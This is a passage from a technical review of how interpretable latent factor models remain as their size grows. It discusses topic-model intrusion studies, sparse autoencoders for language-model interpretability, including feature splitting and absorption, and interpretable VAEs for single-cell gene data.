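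The argument draws on the psychologist John Sweller's theory of cognitive load, which holds that material is hard to understand when its parts interact and a learner has to keep them in mind at once. Someone can learn a thousand foreign words one at a time, because knowing one rarely depends on knowing the others. If Sweller is right, how hard a model is to understand depends more on how many of its factors interact than on how many it has.

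By that standard, a VAE can be much harder to understand than a linear model with the same K, because its factors can interact. If each factor has three settings, five factors have 243 combinations and ten have 59,049.

Topic models also give some support to the exception for sparse use. For the article about the Hearst Foundation gift, for example, a reader needs to consider only about four of LDA's 100 topics. Written notes help too, and Ross and colleagues suggest letting people label and group the sliders in larger models. With notes, a reader doesn't have to remember what each slider does, but still has to work out how the sliders combine.

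### Finding the intruder in a topic

*Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) is the best-known study of how people understand topic models of different sizes. The researchers fitted three kinds of model, each with 50, 100 and 150 topics, to 8,447 *New York Times* articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles. The models were LDA; probabilistic latent semantic indexing (pLSI), an older model that estimates each document's topic proportions separately, without a prior; and the correlated topic model, which lets some topics tend to appear together.

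Their first task, word intrusion, tests whether the words of a topic belong together. A person sees six words in random order. Five are the topic's most probable words, and the sixth is an intruder that is improbable in this topic but common in another. Most people immediately pick "apple" from dog, cat, horse, apple, pig and cow. If the topic has no clear theme, people have to guess, with a one in six chance of being right. Precision is the share of people who find the intruder. In one LDA topic about legislation, seven of the eight people picked "taxis", which was one of the topic's own words.

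Topic intrusion tests whether a model's description of a document makes sense to people. A person reads the title and opening sentences of an article and sees four topics, each as a list of eight words. Three are the topics with the largest shares of the document, and the fourth is an intruder with a small share, which the person tries to pick out. The score is the log of the intruder's share divided by the share of the topic the person picked. If the model gives the intruder 1% of the document and the person picks a topic with 20%, the score is ln(0.01/0.20), or about −3. Picking the intruder gives a score of zero, the best possible.

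Chang and colleagues also measured fit on the 20% of documents they had held back. The table shows the average log-probability per word, where a higher (less negative) number means a better fit.

| Articles | Model | 50 topics | 100 topics | 150 topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | LDA | −7.321 | −7.276 | −7.248 |
| New York Times | Correlated topic model | −7.334 | −7.265 | −7.247 |
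| New York Times | pLSI | −7.338 | −7.283 | −7.238 |
| Wikipedia | LDA | −7.526 | −7.463 | −7.427 |
| Wikipedia | Correlated topic model | −7.533 | −7.439 | −7.387 |
| Wikipedia | pLSI | −7.538 | −7.475 | −7.436 |

Every model fit better each time the number of topics increased. Going from 50 to 150 topics raised the typical probability of a word by 8% to 16%.

People's scores did not improve in the same way. Chang and colleagues report that precision on word intrusion generally fell as likelihood rose, but pLSI is the only model they single out as getting worse with more topics. Topic intrusion scores stayed nearly constant for pLSI and LDA, but fell for the correlated topic model as its likelihood rose. The correlated topic model usually had the better likelihood and the worst results with people.

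On the *New York Times* articles, pLSI with 150 topics had the best held-out fit of all nine models in the table, so its topics seem to have become less coherent while its predictions were still improving. Chang and colleagues suggest that pLSI may have overfitted, but that explanation doesn't fit this result well, because overfitting should eventually lower the probability of held-out documents.

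The trend lines are weaker evidence than they look because each has only three points, one for each number of topics, and likelihood always rose with K. We can't tell whether precision fell because the topics were narrower or because of something else that changed with fit. But the study does show that held-out likelihood is a poor guide for choosing K to get readable topics.

### Later studies of topics

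Hamm and Odrowski (2021), in *Term-Community-Based Topic Detection with Variable Resolution*, asked three social scientists to rate how easily they could interpret topics from 2,225 BBC news articles. They compared LDA with term communities, a method that links words appearing in the same documents and treats each tightly linked group as a topic. Unlike LDA, this method is not a generative model, but a reader still has to interpret its topics. The table counts a topic as clear if it scored at least 4 out of 5.

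| Topics | LDA: average score | LDA: clear topics | Term communities: average score | Term communities: clear topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.0 | 5 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 10 | 4.4 | 9 | 4.8 | 10 |
| 19 | 4.1 | 13 | 4.7 | 18 |
| 27 | 4.0 | 20 | 4.5 | 25 |
| 58 | 3.7 | 39 | 4.2 | 44 |
| 89 | – | – | 3.8 | 67 |

The average topic became harder to interpret, but the number of clear topics kept rising. A larger model therefore helped someone who wanted a separate topic for rugby or aviation, but made the work harder for someone who had to interpret every topic. The search for interpretable directions in image generators showed a similar difference between the number of good directions and their share of all directions.

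Some of the decline may be due to the small size of the collection, which has only about 38 articles per topic when there are 58 topics. The raters found some topics hard to interpret because their words suggested different subjects, and others because they had too few words or only very general ones. A larger collection might have produced more informative words for the same number of topics.

*An Image is Worth $K$ Topics* (2025) applies a topic model to 154,177 images that people posted on Twitter about United Nations climate conferences. Four researchers looked at sets of four images, three from one topic and one from another, and tried to pick out the one from the other topic. They did equally well with 45 and 150 topics, and slightly worse with the smallest model, which had ten. When a model has very few topics, each one has to cover many kinds of image, so its examples may have little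 in common.

The 150-topic model was meant as an example of too many topics. Above 45 topics, many of the extra ones were not meaningfully distinct. The intruder test didn't show this; like ProxAnn, it can miss near-copies of a topic.

*When Numbers Tell Half the Story* (Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues, 2026) compared six topic methods at about 10, 25 and 50 topics, using 16,917 articles on the philosophy of science. In a word intrusion task, five philosophy students saw four words from a topic and one intruder, and tried to pick out the intruder. For most methods, they succeeded more often when there were fewer topics. Their accuracy with BERTopic, which groups similar documents and lists each group's characteristic words, fell from 100% with ten topics to 82% with 54. With LDA, however, they did better with about 50 topics than with ten.

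An automatic coherence score moved in the opposite direction, and was higher at 50 topics than at ten for all six methods. For BERTopic, it rose from 0.52 to 0.62. An analyst who chose K by this score would often have picked a model whose topics the students found less coherent. This also weakens the case for the 53-topic model that Barnett and Diakopoulos chose partly by automatic scores.

Prouteau and colleagues say they don't have enough data for firm conclusions about K. BERTopic's perfect score, for example, is based on ten topics and 50 answers. The intruders also varied in difficulty, and students did slightly worse when the intruder was closer in meaning to the topic's words.

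### Telling topics apart

Word intrusion tests one topic at a time, and Hingmire and colleagues argue that it measures coherence rather than interpretability. They point to two topics from a survey about immigration. The researchers who ran the survey called one "Crime, small amount of jail time, then deportation" and the other "No prison, deportation". The two word lists share five words, including "deport", "illeg" (a shortened form of "illegal") and "person". People could easily spot an unrelated word in either list and still not know which topic was which.

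Prouteau and colleagues designed another task for this problem, called topic word mixing. Students see eight words, four of them in bold, and decide whether they come from one topic or two. In the two-topic questions, the words come from topics that are very similar in the model. A method called Top2Vec had the best score, 0.94 (where 1 is perfect), with ten topics, but scored as low as 0.70 with more. The students agreed with each other much less than on word intrusion (0.27 compared with 0.69, where 0 is chance), so telling similar topics apart seems to be the harder judgement.

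Published studies rarely report this kind of evidence. Ying, Montgomery and Stewart (2021), in *Topics, Concepts, and Measurement*, reviewed 20 articles that mentioned topic models in three leading political science journals. Nineteen gave lists of words, but only five reported a study-specific check of what the topics meant. One of those five compared two of its model's 450 topics with outside events, and another checked one topic out of 46. Readers therefore have little evidence about most of the topics in such large models, though the unchecked topics may not have mattered for the articles' conclusions, and the researchers may have done checks they didn't report.

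### Can language models replace the readers?

Language models could make it much cheaper to test many values of K. *Model Directions, Not Words* (2025) uses a language model to judge which of two topic models has topics that better describe a document, then combines many such comparisons into a score for each topic model. *LLM Reading Tea Leaves* (2024) uses a language model to generate words that describe a document and compares them with the words from a topic model. It also collects words from people for 200 documents and measures how much the scores change when these replace the language model's words.

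Hoyle and colleagues' results suggest that a good language model can stand in for one crowdworker, but all their topic models had 50 topics. No published study appears to have tested whether language models and people agree equally well at small and large K. Agreement might fall as topics become narrower, because a language model may recognise specialised words that most readers don't know. Hingmire and colleagues warn that a language model's answers can depend heavily on the wording of the prompt.

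The largest gap is in testing how well people understand all of a model's factors together. The topic studies use models with up to 150 topics, but a person considers only one topic in word intrusion, at most two in topic word mixing and four in topic intrusion. Ross and colleagues' task requires people to use all the factors together, but it stops at ten dimensions, some of them inactive. No study seems to have taught people every factor of a model, asked them to predict new observations from the factor values, and repeated this with, say, 10, 20 and 50 active factors.

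A language model would be a poor substitute for people in that experiment, because it can answer with hundreds of factor descriptions in its prompt. Its success would not show whether a person could keep track of them.

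## Do very large sparse dictionaries escape the trade-off?

Ross and colleagues doubted that anyone could understand a representation with 100 dimensions, but made an exception for models in which a person needs to consider only a few dimensions at once. Sparse dictionaries are an extreme case of such models, because they can have tens of thousands of latent factors, more than there are observed variables, but only a few are active on any one observation.

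### Sparse coding and its fast approximation

Sparse coding is a linear factor model, x = Bz + ε, in which K is usually larger than D and most entries of z are zero. The full model also adds a constant to each variable. Researchers call B the dictionary and usually call the factors units or features.

With more factors than variables, the factor values remain open even when we know the dictionary. Suppose D is 2 and the dictionary has three columns: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). We can produce the observation (1, 1) by setting the first two factors to 1, by setting the third to 1.41, or by mixing these two recipes. Sparse coding chooses the non-negative values that minimise

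$$\|x - Bz\|^2 + 2\lambda\,(z_1 + z_2 + \dots + z_K).$$

The second term penalises total activity, and λ sets its strength. The total is 2 for the first recipe and 1.41 for the second, so the penalty favours the second, which uses only the third factor. Each column of B must have length 1, since otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking z and enlarging B.

Solving this problem separately for every observation is slow. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead uses a trained encoder to approximate the answer in one step, much as a VAE's encoder approximates the posterior. The usual encoder multiplies x by a table of weights, adds a constant and sets negative results to zero. A popular version, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest values.

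Researchers now use SAEs mainly to interpret the internal activations of language models. For each token (a word or part of a word), every layer computes a list of numbers, which serves as x. In GPT-2 Small, an early language model, D is 768. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained SAEs with 24,576 units on these activations, 32 times as many units as variables. Researchers use so many units because of the superposition hypothesis, the idea that networks store more concepts than they have dimensions by giving them slightly overlapping directions.

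Sparse coding is generative in the sense that its objective follows from a prior and a decoder. If each factor has an exponential prior, with density proportional to $\exp(-z_k/s)$, and the noise is normal with variance σ², then minimising the expression above gives the most probable z for each x, with λ = σ²/s. But the model would be poor at producing new data. Draws from an exponential distribution are never exactly zero, so every factor would be active at once, and independent draws would not reflect which concepts occur together. An SAE is even less of a generative model, because its encoder outputs a single value for each factor instead of a distribution, and TopK has no explicit prior. An SAE still has a decoder, and researchers can put its output back into the language model in place of the original activations.

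### The argument for a large K

In Dalili and Mahdavi's SAEs, about 120 of the 24,576 units (0.5%) are active on each token. If we doubled the dictionary and kept 120 units active, a reader would have no more units to interpret for each token. The decoder is also linear, so each unit adds the same direction to the activation whatever else is active. A reader can therefore consider the active units one at a time, which isn't possible with a VAE whose dimensions interact.

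A list of 120 units is still long, although some studies use about 32. The reader also needs a name for any unit that might appear on the list. Naming all 24,576 units by hand would take about 2,250 hours at the 5.5 minutes per topic that Hingmire and colleagues measured. The list is also useful only if a unit's absence from it means that the concept is absent, and the sparsity penalty makes that inference unreliable.

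### Why the penalty rewards splitting

*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Martin-Linares and Ling, 2026) describes how a unit for punctuation marks may split into separate units for commas, full stops and question marks, leaving no unit for punctuation in general. To see why, suppose the activation for each mark is the sum of two directions of length 1, one shared by all punctuation and one specific to that mark, with all the directions at right angles to each other. The table compares three dictionaries, ignoring the slight shrinkage of factor values that the penalty causes.

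| Units in the dictionary | Active on a comma | Total activity | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit for all three marks | 1 | 1.15 | 0.67 |
| Punctuation, comma, full stop, question mark | 2 | 2.00 | 0 |
| Comma, full stop, question mark | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |

If the dictionary has room for only one unit, the best choice is a general punctuation unit, which leaves a third of each activation's squared length unexplained. With more room, the model can reconstruct every mark exactly. The objective favours the third dictionary, which drops the general unit, because it reconstructs the marks as well as the second does with 29% less activity and one fewer unit. Many readers would prefer the second, which has both the general concept and the specific ones.

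Splitting is a sign of over-extraction in factor analysis, but here it is the best solution, even though punctuation is a real component of the data.

### Absorption

In absorption, a general unit remains in the dictionary but is inactive wherever a more specific unit is active. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, discusses a known example, a unit for words starting with S that doesn't respond to "short".

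Suppose the activation for most S words is a direction s, and the activation for "short" is s + w, where w has the same length as s and is at right angles to it. A dictionary with the units s and w needs a total activity of 2 to represent "short". If we replace w with a unit of the same length that points along s + w, that unit can represent "short" alone with an activity of 1.41, and the S unit stays off. Both dictionaries have two units and reconstruct every word exactly, so absorption can occur without an increase in K. Absorption lowers the penalty for any positive strengths a and b of the two components, because √(a² + b²) is less than a + b.

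Someone who reads the S unit's top examples, such as "sun" and "sand", would give it a reasonable name and have no reason to expect the gap. Dalili and Mahdavi measured how often all of a letter's main units in GPT-2 were below a threshold while another unit carried a substantial part of the information about the letter. The rate was 21.4% for the best of three ordinary SAEs.

Dorrell shows that splitting and absorption both follow from a condition that any two units must satisfy at an optimum. The condition uses unit 2's deviation from its overall mean, divided by the distance between that mean and unit 2's lowest value. The negative of the cosine of the angle between the two units' directions must lie within the range this ratio takes across all observations where unit 1 is off.

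Suppose unit 2 has the value 1 on a tenth of observations and 0 on the rest, so its mean is 0.1. The calculation gives −1 when unit 2 is off and 9 when it is on. If unit 2 is sometimes on while unit 1 is off, the range runs from −1 to 9, and the two units can have any directions. But if unit 1 means "dog" and unit 2 means "labrador", unit 2 is never on while unit 1 is off. The only possible value is then −1, so the cosine must be 1 and the two directions must be identical. A dictionary with a "labrador" unit and a separate "dog" unit that responds to every dog therefore can't be optimal. Splitting avoids this conflict by giving each breed its own unit, and absorption avoids it by restricting "dog" to breeds without their own unit.

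The theory assumes ideal sparse coding without an encoder, but trained SAEs seem to fit its predictions. Dorrell checked about 14 million pairs of units in an SAE for GPT-2 Small and found no violations on the kind of web text used to train it, but did find some on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. One unit that responded to islands and beaches in web text responded to nested indentation in code, so a name based on one kind of text may be wrong for another.

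The SAE's objective would remove a general "dog" unit even if the language model had the concept, so the absence of such a unit is not evidence that the model lacks it.

### Where splitting stops

When a VAE has more dimensions than it needs, training can leave the extra ones unused. Sparse coding does much less to limit how many units are used. If two units with different directions are active on an observation, a new unit that points straight at that observation can reconstruct it with less activity, like the third column in the first example. Dorrell shows that with enough units, some optimal dictionary gives each observation its own unit.

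Fewer units are enough if many observations lie in the same direction from the model's constant term. Observations within λ of that constant need no unit. More generally, an extra unit can't improve an optimal solution once every observation's reconstruction error has length λ or less, so a stronger penalty stops the splitting earlier.

In the extreme case, a dictionary has one unit for each training example. Each example can then be described by a single active unit, but naming the units means naming the training examples one by one. A dictionary can therefore be hard to read even if each input activates only a few units.

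Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that strong sparsity penalties limit the number of features an SAE finds in a small network. They trained a network with 64 neurons on three tasks, each of which was to tell whether a group of four bits contained an odd number of ones. They then trained SAEs with 32 to 1,024 units on its activations and counted the features, giving little weight to units with little activity. With a penalty of 0.1 or more, the count levelled off as the dictionary grew. With a penalty of 0.01, it kept rising, and with a penalty of 10, the SAE suppressed features altogether.

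These puzzles limit how many features can be useful, but language may have no comparable limit. A stronger penalty doesn't restore the general units, because in the punctuation example the dictionary without a general unit is better for any λ that leaves the units active.

### Different runs find different units

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, found that SAEs trained with different random seeds learn somewhat different dictionaries, even though sparse factors are far from normally distributed, which ought to help fix their directions. They trained TopK SAEs with 4,096 units, 40 of them active at a time, on Pythia-160M, a small language model, and matched the units of different runs by direction. The average cosine between matched units was 0.81, so the dictionaries were fairly similar.

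The active units overlapped less between runs. Nelson and colleagues divided the number of matched units active in both runs by the number active in either, and got 0.40. Out of 40 active units in one run, only about 23 had a match that was active in the other. Retraining the SAE would therefore give a noticeably different description of the same text.

They also prove that, for some dictionaries, two encoders can be equally accurate but activate different units even when the dictionary is perfectly stable, much as two recipes produced the observation (1, 1). Ruling this out requires units that are active on the same or similar inputs to have directions nearly at right angles.

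Their identifiable SAE (iSAE) allows negative values, so one unit can represent a direction and its opposite. It also penalises active units whose directions are too far from right angles. One version also replaces the single-step encoder with a five-step one. The table shows how much the active units in different runs overlap as these changes are added. DINOv2 is an image model.

| Model | Simulated data | Pythia-160M | DINOv2 |
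|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| With negative values | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| With the penalty as well | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| With the five-step encoder as well | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.36 |

The last version was almost perfectly stable on simulated data but the least stable of the four on both real models. It also had the lowest reconstruction error on both, so again a better fit did not determine which factors the model finds. Nelson and colleagues suspect that the remaining problem is optimisation.

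All these SAEs had the same number of units. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) varied the size of the dictionary in simulated data with 768 variables and about 60 active factors per observation. The table shows the average cosine between the true and learned directions when all factors were equally common.

| True factors | SAE with a standard encoder | TopK SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
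| 6,144 | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| 9,216 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| 12,288 | 0.37 | 0.18 |

Random directions would score between about 0.1 and 0.15, so the TopK SAE found almost nothing in the largest case. Each factor was active in fewer observations there, about 4,900 out of a million compared with 19,500 in the smallest case. Having less data per factor can't be the main reason, though, because a method without an encoder recovered the factors almost perfectly from the same amount of data.

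### Experiments with dictionaries of different sizes

Ahmed, Mohammed and Asilian Bidgoli (2026), in *Med-SegLens*, trained SAEs on a network that outlines tumours in brain scans, using dictionaries with 8, 16 and 32 units per variable. The smallest had broad units that were harder to interpret, while the largest had more splitting and many more dead units, which never become active. They chose 16 as the best compromise.

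They measured reconstruction and counted dead units but didn't measure how well people could interpret the three dictionaries. They also say that larger dictionaries have more units that each respond to a single concept. Their choice may therefore reflect problems with dead and fragmented units more than any difficulty in interpreting the remaining units.

A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a language model's activations to change its behaviour. It often mixes several concepts, which *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues, 2026) separates using SAEs. One experiment compared activations from safe and unsafe answers, using SAEs with 16 to 128 units, of which four were active on average. These dictionaries are sparse but not especially large, since even 128 is far fewer than the number of variables.

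A language model described how steering with each unit changed the answers. Later steps removed units that were irrelevant, had inaccurate descriptions or duplicated other units. To measure consistency, Hiramatsu and colleagues had a language model name the main concept that a unit added to each of 128 answers, then calculated how similar the names were.

| Units | Units kept | Share kept | Average consistency of kept units |
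|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7 | 44% | 0.44 |
| 32 | 8 | 25% | 0.48 |
| 64 | 18 | 28% | 0.54 |
| 128 | 33 | 26% | 0.56 |

The number of usable units rose, but they made up a smaller share of the total, as Hamm and Odrowski found for topics. The concepts also became narrower. With 16 units, one covered cyberattacks that gain access to computer systems, while the 64-unit version had separate units for malware, hacking techniques, software vulnerabilities and attacks that overload a server. The kept units became more consistent on average, although this average leaves out the growing number of rejected units.

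The amount of judging rose with the number of units. Each relevant unit required scores for 128 answers, so the maximum was 2,048 scores with 16 units and 16,384 with 128. Hiramatsu and colleagues used 16 units in their main experiments partly for this reason, although that size had the lowest consistency.

Martin-Linares and Ling summarise the results of SAEBench, a collection of tests for SAEs on language models. Larger SAEs reconstruct activations better, but their performance often levels off or gets worse on practical tasks, such as detecting a concept from a few units or removing a concept from the model.

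Automated interpretability scores measure only how well a language model's description of a unit predicts which new texts activate it. Splitting could raise the average score by producing narrow units that are easy to describe, such as one for commas. Absorption could lower it, because a good description of an absorbed unit has to include the exceptions where the unit doesn't activate. Since each unit is scored separately, a higher average in a larger dictionary wouldn't show that the dictionary as a whole was easier to read.

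### Nested dictionaries

Matryoshka SAEs are designed to preserve general units. Their units have a fixed order, with several cut-off points dividing them into groups. Training minimizes the sum of the reconstruction errors from using only the first group, only the first two groups, and so on, so each of these sets has to reconstruct the activations without the later units.

In the punctuation example, suppose the first group contains only one unit. A general punctuation unit gives an average squared error of 0.67 across the three marks. A comma unit reconstructs commas exactly but has an error of 1.5 on each of the other two marks, for an average of 1.0. The general unit is therefore the better choice, and if it stopped activating on commas, the first group's error would rise, though later units can still specialise.

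According to Martin-Linares and Ling, SAEBench found that this design substantially reduced splitting and absorption in Google's language model Gemma-2-2B, and that performance improved or stayed stable as the dictionary grew. Dalili and Mahdavi's results for GPT-2 are less favourable. Their Matryoshka SAE had the lowest average absorption (46.4%) of three ordinary types for families of concepts such as weekdays and colours, but another type had the lowest rate of full absorption for first letters.

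Martin-Linares and Ling also looked for a small set of units that remains useful when the rest of the SAE changes. They trained a Matryoshka SAE with about 65,000 units in seven rounds. After each round, they selected the units in the first group that contributed most to the language model's predictions, kept those units' encoder weights for the next round and reinitialized everything else. The selections from the last two rounds had 197 units in common, few enough for a person to read. The two rounds didn't find these units independently, because each new round started with the encoder weights of the units already selected.

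### Groups for concepts with several dimensions

Some concepts need more than one direction. Dalili and Mahdavi show that in Mistral-7B, another language model, the months form a ring in calendar order. Two directions span the ring's plane. But if only one unit can be active at a time, reaching every point on the ring to within 10% of its radius takes 16 directions, even if units can have negative values. Getting within 1% takes 158.

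In general, the number of directions must provably grow at least in proportion to (radius/error) raised to the power (d − k)/k, where d is the number of dimensions of the concept and k is the number of units that can represent it at once. Once k reaches d, d directions are enough. The usual sparsity penalty still favours extra directions, because representing a month with one unit that points straight at it takes less total activity than combining two units at right angles.

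Their alternative, SASA, switches whole groups of units on and off. For GPT-2, they used 4,096 groups of six units, with 20 groups active on each token. For each measure, the table compares SASA with the best of the three ordinary SAEs, which had the same number of units and about the same number active.

| Measure | Best ordinary SAE | SASA |
|---|---|---|
| Full absorption, first letters | 21.4% | 8.7% |
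| Average absorption, concept families | 46.4% | 23.9% |
| Correctly identifying a member, such as the weekday | 68.9% | 86.2% |
| Automated interpretability score | 88.4% | 83.2% |
| Language model performance kept | 99.7% | 98.7% |

A reader considers 20 groups per token instead of 120 units, but each group is harder to describe. One group in GPT-2 responds to days, months, years and seasons. A name like "time" covers all of them but doesn't explain what the group's six numbers mean. Dalili and Mahdavi suggest that combining related values in one group may explain the lower interpretability score.

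The rotation problem also occurs inside each group. The objective depends on the group's overall strength and its reconstruction, and neither changes if we rotate the group's six axes, so the objective leaves 15 rotation angles undetermined in each group. A reader can safely interpret the space a group covers, or the positions of months within it, but has no basis for naming the individual axes.

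### Sparse coding without an encoder

Choi and colleagues return to solving the sparse coding problem separately for each observation. Their method, ConSDL, first finds which units should be active, then recalculates their values without the sparsity penalty, which would make them too small. It also penalises very similar directions among active units. ConSDL recovered the true factors almost perfectly in the simulations, including those with 12,288 factors.

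Part of the improvement comes from removing the encoder. When Choi and colleagues kept the dictionary of a standard SAE but solved for the factor values directly, the correlation between estimated and true values rose from 0.83 to 0.98 with 3,072 true factors. With 12,288, it rose only from 0.16 to 0.17, because the SAE had learned the wrong dictionary. Large dictionaries therefore need better factor values throughout training as well as afterwards.

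On four real language and image models, units matched across different ConSDL runs had an average cosine similarity of 0.84, 1.9% above the strongest SAE. Agreement between factor values improved more, by 13.3%. These models are small, and ConSDL takes longer to train than an SAE, so it isn't clear whether it would work for the largest dictionaries.

Without ConSDL's added penalty on similar directions, a version for the image model CLIP scored higher on consistency between runs, but 5,564 of its 12,288 units were near-copies of others. The full method had about one near-copy. A dictionary can therefore look stable partly because it contains many near-copies.

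Concepts can still divide as the dictionary grows, even when its units are more stable. ConSDL found one unit for golden retrievers in CLIP with a dictionary of 3,072 units, but six corresponding units with a dictionary of 12,288, for features such as fur, tails, muzzle shapes and puppies. Standard and TopK SAEs kept nearly the same retriever unit at both sizes. ConSDL's six units often responded to the same images, so they are more like a list of the dog's attributes than like the separate units for commas and full stops. CLIP produces a separate set of activations for each patch of an image and one for the image as a whole. The larger dictionary had about 128 active units for each set, compared with 32 in the smaller one, so its more detailed descriptions were also about four times as long.

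## Can a model be built so that its factors stay readable as it grows?

With a sparse dictionary, someone has to work out what the units mean after training. Some researchers instead design models that need less of this work, by restricting how the factors can affect the data, choosing the factors' names before training, or training some of the factors on labels.

### A linear decoder with a neural encoder

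A VAE is hard to read mainly because of its decoder, since the encoder only estimates the factor values. *Interpretable factor models of single-cell RNA-seq via variational autoencoders* (Svensson, Gayoso and colleagues, 2020) therefore keeps the neural encoder but replaces the decoder with a table of loadings. The resulting model, a linearly decoded VAE (LDVAE), describes gene activity in single cells, with a noise distribution suited to counts. The encoder keeps it fast, and fitting ten factors to 1,949,131 cells took less than an hour on a consumer graphics card.

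They also fitted 20 factors to 125,775 cells from mouse embryos. Factor 2 has large loadings for two genes important in the epiblast, the tissue that develops into the embryo itself. Factor 17 has large loadings for genes that code for part of haemoglobin and are active in developing red blood cells. A biologist can interpret both factors from the table, as we did with the school marks.

Svensson and colleagues tried four versions of LDVAE and found that all four reconstructed the cells less accurately than the plain VAE, though they describe the loss as small. The versions whose factor values were positive and summed to one were easier to interpret than those with a normal prior, but they reconstructed the data less accurately.

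A linear decoder may also need more factors for the same data. Suppose that as cells mature, gene A becomes steadily more active, while gene B becomes more active and then less. A nonlinear decoder can describe both genes with one factor, "maturity". A linear decoder needs two, because raising a single factor can only move gene B in one direction. The restriction therefore replaces a few hard-to-read factors with more factors that are each easy to read.

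The analyst still has to name every column. The linear decoder also doesn't remove the rotation problem. With a normal prior, the choice of axes again depends on the encoder's noise.

### Limiting which factors each variable depends on

The sparse VAE, which Moran and colleagues introduced in 2022, keeps a nonlinear decoder but gives each variable access to only a few factors. For variable j, the model is

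$$x_j = f_j(w_{j1}z_1,\; w_{j2}z_2,\; \dots,\; w_{jK}z_K) + \varepsilon_j.$$

A prior on the weights w pushes most of them towards zero. The table of weights shows which variables each factor affects, but not the shape of the effect, which loadings would give. If there are enough anchor features, the factors are also identifiable.

The oi-VAE (Ainsworth et al., 2018) applies the same idea to groups of variables that the analyst defines in advance. In recordings of human movement, for example, each group can be the measurements of one joint. Each group has its own decoder network, and a penalty removes unneeded connections between factors and groups. A reader can then see that a factor affects, say, only the left knee and ankle.

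These designs limit how fast the reader's work grows with K. If each variable depends on at most three factors, and we try three settings of each factor, there are 27 combinations per variable, whether the model has ten factors or a hundred. The reader still has to name each factor, but doesn't have to understand how all of them interact.

A model that penalises broad effects assumes, as a search for sparse loadings does, that each factor affects only a few variables. This assumption may be false. If a true factor affects almost every variable, the model may fit worse or split that factor into several narrow ones.

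### Adding loadings to a nonlinear decoder

*siVAE*, by Choi, Li and Quon (2023), adds loadings to a nonlinear model without restricting its decoder. One encoder computes a cell's K factor values from its activity across all genes, and a second computes a gene's K loadings from its activity across all cells. A nonlinear network then combines the factor values and loadings to predict the gene's activity in the cell.

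This set-up doesn't require a gene's third loading to be related to the cell's third factor, so the training objective includes a small penalty on the difference between the observed activity and the sum of the factor values weighted by the loadings. If the penalty's weight is zero, the loadings need not mean anything. As the weight rises to 100, the model's performance approaches that of a linear version.

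Choi, Li and Quon tested the factor values by checking how well a simple classifier could recognise 40 cell types among 177,376 fetal liver cells from only two latent dimensions. With the penalty at its default weight of 0.05, siVAE did about as well as a plain VAE and slightly worse than it did with no penalty. LDVAE did much worse than both siVAE and the plain VAE.

The linear decoder explains only part of LDVAE's poor result. A linear version of siVAE also beat LDVAE, and siVAE got worse when it used a noise model for counts, as LDVAE does. Testing with only two dimensions also puts a linear decoder at a disadvantage, and more factors could close some of the gap.

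The loadings seem to describe the decoder well. Their rank correlation with the results of DeepLIFT, a standard method for tracing a network's output to its inputs, was 0.98. This comparison also used two dimensions, so it doesn't show whether the loadings would be as accurate with 50. Each loading is a single number for one gene and one factor, so it leaves out more as the factors interact more.

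### Taking the names from a catalogue

Biologists have catalogued many sets of genes that work together. One widely used collection lists 50 core processes, and the studies below use 674 sets from the Reactome database. In *f-scLVM*, Buettner, Pratanwanich and colleagues (2017) assign one of these sets to each factor before fitting the model. Each factor takes the name of its set, so nobody has to name hundreds of factors by hand.

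f-scLVM is a linear factor model in which each loading is either exactly zero or drawn from a normal distribution. A gene in the factor's set probably has a non-zero loading, and any other gene probably has a loading of zero. The model treats the catalogue as evidence that may contain errors, so a strong pattern in the data can add a gene to a set or remove one. Each factor also has a parameter for its overall strength, which shrinks if the factor explains nothing in the data. An analyst can therefore start with hundreds of named factors and read only the strongest.

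Buettner and colleagues tried this on 182 mouse stem cells whose stage in the cell-division cycle they knew from an experiment. The model picked five of 44 core processes. One was the "G2/M checkpoint", a control point before division, and its factor distinguished cells that had reached this phase from the others. The model also added two genes to the gene set, both already known to regulate cell division.

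They recommend catalogues with tens to hundreds of sets. The limit they mention is computing time, which grows in proportion to the number of factors.

*VEGA is an interpretable generative model for inferring biological network activity* (Seninge, Anastopoulos and colleagues, 2021) builds the catalogue into a VAE. The encoder is an ordinary neural network, but the decoder is linear and connects each factor only to the genes in its set. Loadings can't be negative, so a higher factor value always means more activity. In a model using the 674 Reactome sets, the factor for interferon signalling separated blood cells treated with interferon from untreated ones.

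They also checked one factor's name against a gene outside that factor's set. In cells from lab-grown brain tissue, the factor for cell division accounted for 64% of the variance in MKI67, a standard marker of dividing cells. This is better evidence for the name than the genes used to choose it, but it isn't fully independent, because MKI67 was probably among the encoder's inputs.

### When the catalogue is wrong or incomplete

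When Buettner and colleagues applied f-scLVM to 3,005 brain cells, it revised the catalogue's gene sets for the 20 strongest named factors, adding an average of 10% of genes and removing 3%. One of the strongest factors, "muscle contraction", divided the cells associated with blood vessels into two groups, and several of the genes added to it are markers of the smooth muscle in vessel walls. The name was reasonable, but it could look like a mistake to a reader who didn't know that the brain sample contained blood vessels.

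In simulations, f-scLVM corrected the catalogue very well when 1% to 10% of the entries were wrong, and less well as the errors increased. The simulated data followed the linear model that f-scLVM assumes, so real errors may be harder to correct.

Corrections can also make a name misleading. Suppose most cells of one type are dividing and most cells of another are not. The genes for cell division and cell type then vary together. Buettner and colleagues warn that the model may merge two such processes into one factor, which would keep the name of only one. As a safeguard, their program adds unnamed factors if a factor gains or loses at least as many genes as its original set contained.

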